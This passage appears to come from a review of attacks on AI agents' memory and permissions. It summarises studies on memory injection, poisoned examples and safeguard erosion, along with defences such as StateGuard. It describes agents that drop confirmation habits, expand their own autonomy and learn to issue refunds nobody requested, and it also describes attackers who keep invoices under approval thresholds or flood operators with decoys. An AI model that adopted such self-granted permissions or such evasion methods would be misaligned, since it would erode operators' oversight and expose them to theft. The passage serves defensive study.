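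Sunil and colleagues argue that a real hospital system, with millions of records, would be very hard to attack. This seems too optimistic, since a new patient may have no earlier entries. Their experiment also used only one pair of patients and gave the attacker two to four messages, whereas in most of the MINJA tests the attacker had 15 questions and sent each in several versions.

### Permissions, including ones that nobody granted

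Suppose an agent asks its operator before paying an invoice, and offers to pay that supplier's future invoices without asking. The operator accepts after five correct invoices, and the sixth is for goods that never arrive. As at the refund desk, the supplier has used honest requests to end the review. The operator can quickly find the permission in a short list and revoke it, but the sixth invoice has already been paid, and nothing prompts them to look until the accounts fail to balance. A permission capped at £200 a month would limit the theft to that amount each month, however many honest invoices the supplier had sent first.

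An agent's memory can also lead it to act as if it had a permission. In *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) studied how this might happen without an attacker. They ran 24-turn conversations about everyday tasks on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that keeps its long-term memory and instructions in text files, and then examined how the files had changed. The danger is that the agent turns a remark about one task, such as "no need to check with me", into a general rule.

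The researchers gave each changed file $f$ a severity from 0 to 3 for weaker confirmation habits ($h_A$), broader use of tools ($h_T$) and more unchecked autonomy ($h_U$). The harm score of a conversation is

$$\sum_f W_f\,\frac{h_A(f)+h_T(f)+h_U(f)}{3},$$

where the weight $W_f$ is 3 for files that hold core memory and instructions, 2 for profiles and 1 for short-term notes. A change to the main memory file with severities of 2, 1 and 1 would therefore score 4. Across four language models, the average for routine conversations ranged from 3.9 to 6.7.

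The researchers also made versions of the conversations, each with one planted item. In the version most relevant to outsiders, the item was a note from an external source, such as a web page. The note raised the average score slightly for two models and lowered it slightly for the other two, so it seems to have added little to the effect of the ordinary conversation.

These results call for some caution because a language model wrote the conversations to follow seven patterns. One of these, the gradual erosion of confirmations, scored highest on three of the four models. Conversations built from 50 real chats scored lower, though they still produced risky changes on every model. The score also measures what the agents wrote down, which may not match how often they would later act without asking.

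### Which earlier attacks carry over

The evidence from agents is strongest for attacks that use carefully chosen examples. In *OEP*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) gave agents correctly solved problems whose method works only in unusual cases, hoping that the agents would turn it into a general rule. With GPT-4o, the attack succeeded in 10% to 18% of tests when it used the correct solutions alone, and in 52% to 72% when each solution came with a warning that any other method would end in disaster. The attack therefore depended mostly on the warnings, which an attentive operator could question. Mixing in ordinary cases also weakened it.

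An agent can learn a bad rule even from honest ratings. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, gave agents invented records of past actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models then chose whatever had been rated well before, against the interests of the user or the business. In one example, a customer-service agent offers refunds nobody requested. Customers supply both the requests and the ratings in such a system, so a group of them could presumably train it to do this on purpose.

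Some evidence also suggests that an agent's safeguards can weaken gradually. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it built up memories from ordinary programming tasks, and 54.4% afterwards. That experiment had no attacker. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) included one in *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* and found that individually harmless tasks can combine in memory to weaken an agent's safeguards, although the effect was smaller when the agent already had a lot of other experience.

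The limits that protect a traffic detector from slow poisoning do not apply to an agent's memory, because those limits depend on the detector averaging the attacker's traffic with all the legitimate traffic. An agent that retrieves only the three most similar entries ignores the rest, so three bad entries on the subject of the current task could outweigh ten thousand good ones on other subjects.

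An attacker who knows that an agent asks for approval only above £500 could send it invoices for £499, and the operator would never get to correct how the agent handles them. None of these experiments tests an outsider who shapes the queue of actions awaiting an operator's approval, so the case for attacks that exploit predictable escalation still rests on analogy. The closest experiment is Xu and colleagues' study, in which confirmation habits weakened without an attacker.

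The argument that attackers could succeed by flooding an agent's operator with decoys also rests on analogy. An operator with 200 requests to approve would probably read each one less carefully, but the experiments on agents do not measure this. Agents may even help defend against floods. Microsoft offers one that sorts the suspicious emails employees report. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of these reports are false alarms in most organisations, and the agent resolves them so that analysts need not sort through each one. Decoys would then mostly waste computing time. But if the agent wrongly resolves a phishing email as harmless, an analyst may never label it.

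### What makes agents easier to defend

An agent can often see more of a case than the refund desk's software could, such as the email thread, the contract and the supplier's earlier invoices. It can therefore distinguish more of the cases that a person would, which should make it harder for an attacker to exploit missing information. But outsiders write much of that extra text, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that false memories were most effective when they resembled useful background to the task.

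Messages to agents also tend to come from identifiable senders, so an operator can require approval before anyone outside the organisation changes an address, a bank account or a permission. MINJA would fail if users had separate memories, although Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker could hijack the victim's account. Torres and colleagues warn that contractors and employees can write more convincing messages than strangers, because they know colleagues' names and current projects. Even then, recording each memory's source would help with cleanup, because an operator who found one bad entry could find everything else from the same sender.

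Operators can approve what an agent learns separately from what it does. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, for example, can learn from analysts' feedback only if that feedback is explicit and approved, and so far only for email and collaboration alerts. This slows learning, but it means that allowing an action doesn't automatically endorse a general rule.

Attempts to automate the checks have had uneven results. Pulipaka and colleagues instructed assistants to distrust requests in documents to remember things. The best version of the instructions cut the rate at which Kimi K2.6 stored false preferences and beliefs from 95% to 6%, but an attack redesigned to beat it raised the rate to 65%. Both attacks failed completely with Claude and Gemini. Sunil and colleagues had a model score how far to trust each candidate memory. GPT-4o-mini rejected all 23 that it scored, which kept out malicious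 entries but left the memory empty. Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 82, all with a perfect score, and 54 of them were malicious.

Xu and colleagues' defence, StateGuard, checks the agent's files after each conversation and reverses changes that look risky. In its strongest form, three language models check each change for weaker confirmation, broader tool use and more autonomy, then vote on it. This version cut the average harm score to between 0.03 and 0.14, missed only 4% to 5% of risky changes, and cost less than half a cent per conversation. It also reversed 49% to 61% of the harmless changes, so an agent would lose about half of what its user wanted it to learn.

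The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead of reversing them automatically. That would keep more useful changes but also create another review queue. If an agent made 20 harmless changes a day and StateGuard flagged 59% of them, the user would have about 12 to check. An outsider whose emails prompted another 40 harmless changes would add about 24 more.
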